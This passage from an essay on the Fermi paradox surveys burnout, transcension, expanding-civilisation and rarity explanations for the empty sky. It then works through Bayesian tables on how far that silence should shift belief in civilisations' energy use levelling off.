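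Suppose the first innovation postpones the crisis by 100 years and each later one by half as long as the one before, while developing an innovation always takes 10 years. The first five innovations postpone the crisis by 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years, so the sixth arrives too late. Wong and Bartlett call this point "asymptotic burnout". A civilisation that sees it coming may instead choose stability and wellbeing over growth and lose its desire to expand. Both outcomes make a civilisation hard to detect.

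The argument depends on innovation having a minimum duration, much like Ord's argument about generation time. Machine researchers might shorten that minimum by a large factor, which would postpone the crisis but not remove it. What holds for cities also may not hold for a planet, because cities can import energy and people and a planet mostly can't. A long-lived Type II or Type III civilisation would be a clear counterexample. *Planetary scientists suggest a solution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) points out that a civilisation close to collapse would be using enormous amounts of energy, so a brief flare of waste heat would fit the theory.

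*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* argues only that exponential growth can't be sustained, so the absence of visible alien civilisations would rule out civilisations that expand exponentially but not slower ones. Slower growth need not have a ceiling.

### Turning inward

John Smart's transcension hypothesis (2012) accepts that technology keeps improving, but proposes that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser computers instead of spreading out. Communication takes longer over larger distances, so minds that think very fast have a reason to stay close together. Hutter's inward explosion would then continue without an outward one ever starting.

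However, even a small civilisation would be visible if it used enough power. If a computer the size of the Earth used the Sun's whole output, its surface would have to be about 60,000 kelvin to radiate the heat away, ten times as hot as the Sun's surface. Dense civilisations can therefore hide only if they use little energy or put their heat somewhere that doesn't radiate it, such as a black hole. The hypothesis also requires nearly every civilisation to make the same choice. Finding one old civilisation spread across many stars would refute it, but seeing none can't confirm it, because an empty galaxy would look the same.

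### Expansion that has not reached us yet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and co-authors, proposes that some civilisations do keep growing and expanding, but that they are rare. These "loud" civilisations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy. No new civilisation like ours can arise in a region they have reached. Observers who see an empty sky must therefore live where loud civilisations have not yet arrived.

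Their main argument for this is that humanity seems to have appeared early. If evolution has to pass through six very unlikely steps in order, the chance of completing them all rises with the sixth power of the time available. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long would then be a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small stars last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Humanity's early appearance makes sense if expanding civilisations will soon take all the empty places.

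The faster a civilisation expands, the less time observers have to see it before it reaches them. If a civilisation a billion light years away expands at 90% of the speed of light, its craft arrive 111 million years after the first light from its expansion, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At half the speed of light, they arrive a billion years after that light, which gives observers nine times as long to notice. The model therefore fits an empty sky best if expansion is very fast.

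Discovering that small stars can't support complex life would weaken the model, because humanity would no longer look so early. Corbet notes that such stars produce strong flares, and that early searches for atmospheres on two planets of the small star TRAPPIST-1 have not been promising. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion has to be visible. If machines spread without capturing much starlight, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and searches for artefacts become more useful.

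### Civilisations may simply be rare

The absence of visible alien civilisations needs no special explanation if there are none to see. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the paradox comes from treating very uncertain quantities as if they were known. Once the uncertainty is included, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe.

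Suppose, as a simplified example, that the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and that the chance of any one of them producing a civilisation is equally likely to be 10^−2, 10^−6, 10^−10, 10^−14 or 10^−18. The expected number of civilisations, averaged over the five cases, is 20 million, which makes the silence look baffling. But nearly all of that average comes from the first case. In two of the five cases the expected number is 0.0001 or less, so there is a 40% chance that the galaxy is almost certainly empty.

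Sandberg, Drexler and Ord also point out that explanations based on behaviour have to hold almost without exception. If 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still fill the galaxy. Of Corbet's 100,000 civilisations, a thousand would survive. A physical limit on technology could be a reliable enough explanation, because it would apply to every civilisation. Boredom, burnout and a change of aims are less convincing, because a single group that behaved differently could be enough to make alien life visible.

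The rarity of civilisations would explain the silence however they later develop. If we are alone, an empty sky is no evidence of whether growth levels off after a singularity, because there is no other civilisation to have gone through one. For the same reason, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reject the inference that the silence is a bad sign for human survival.

### How far the silence should shift beliefs

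Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose someone thinks civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare, and their energy use is equally likely to level off far below Type II or keep growing. If the two questions are independent, each of the four combinations starts at 25%. The chances of silence below are assumptions.

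| Combination | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, low plateau | 25% | 95% | 32% |
| Common, continued growth | 25% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Rare, low plateau | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| Rare, continued growth | 25% | 100% | 34% |

The silence almost rules out the possibility that civilisations are common and keep growing. It hardly distinguishes common civilisations with a low plateau from rare civilisations, whether those plateau or keep growing, because we would expect an empty sky in all three cases. When we sum the rows, belief in a low plateau rises from 50% to 66%, and belief in rarity from 50% to 67%.

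How much the first figure rises depends on how likely rarity seemed beforehand:

| Chance of rarity before | Belief in a low plateau before | Belief in a low plateau after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 50% | 52% |

Anyone confident that civilisations are common in the galaxy has to take a plateau seriously, but the silence is weak evidence for anyone who thinks they may be rare. Rarity is hard to dismiss because nobody knows how often life begins. The result also depends on the assumed 2% chance of silence if civilisations are common and keep growing. That chance might be 50% if expansion is often hard to detect, or if mature civilisations save their energy for a colder universe. Belief in a low plateau would then rise only from 50% to 57%.

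Even this weak evidence concerns only energy use. Forethought estimates that 18 of the 32 orders of magnitude come from better software and more efficient chips, which need no extra energy. A civilisation could gain all 18, finish most of its science and still be no easier to detect than humanity. The searches therefore provide almost no evidence about whether knowledge, intelligence or efficiency levels off, and they cannot distinguish a plateau in technology from a decision to stop collecting energy.

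We would learn far more about whether development levels off from finding other civilisations than from continued silence. If radio telescopes picked up leaked signals from several independent neighbouring civilisations, rarity would no longer explain the missing Dyson spheres. Under the same assumptions, the probability that energy use levels off far below Type II would rise to 98%.
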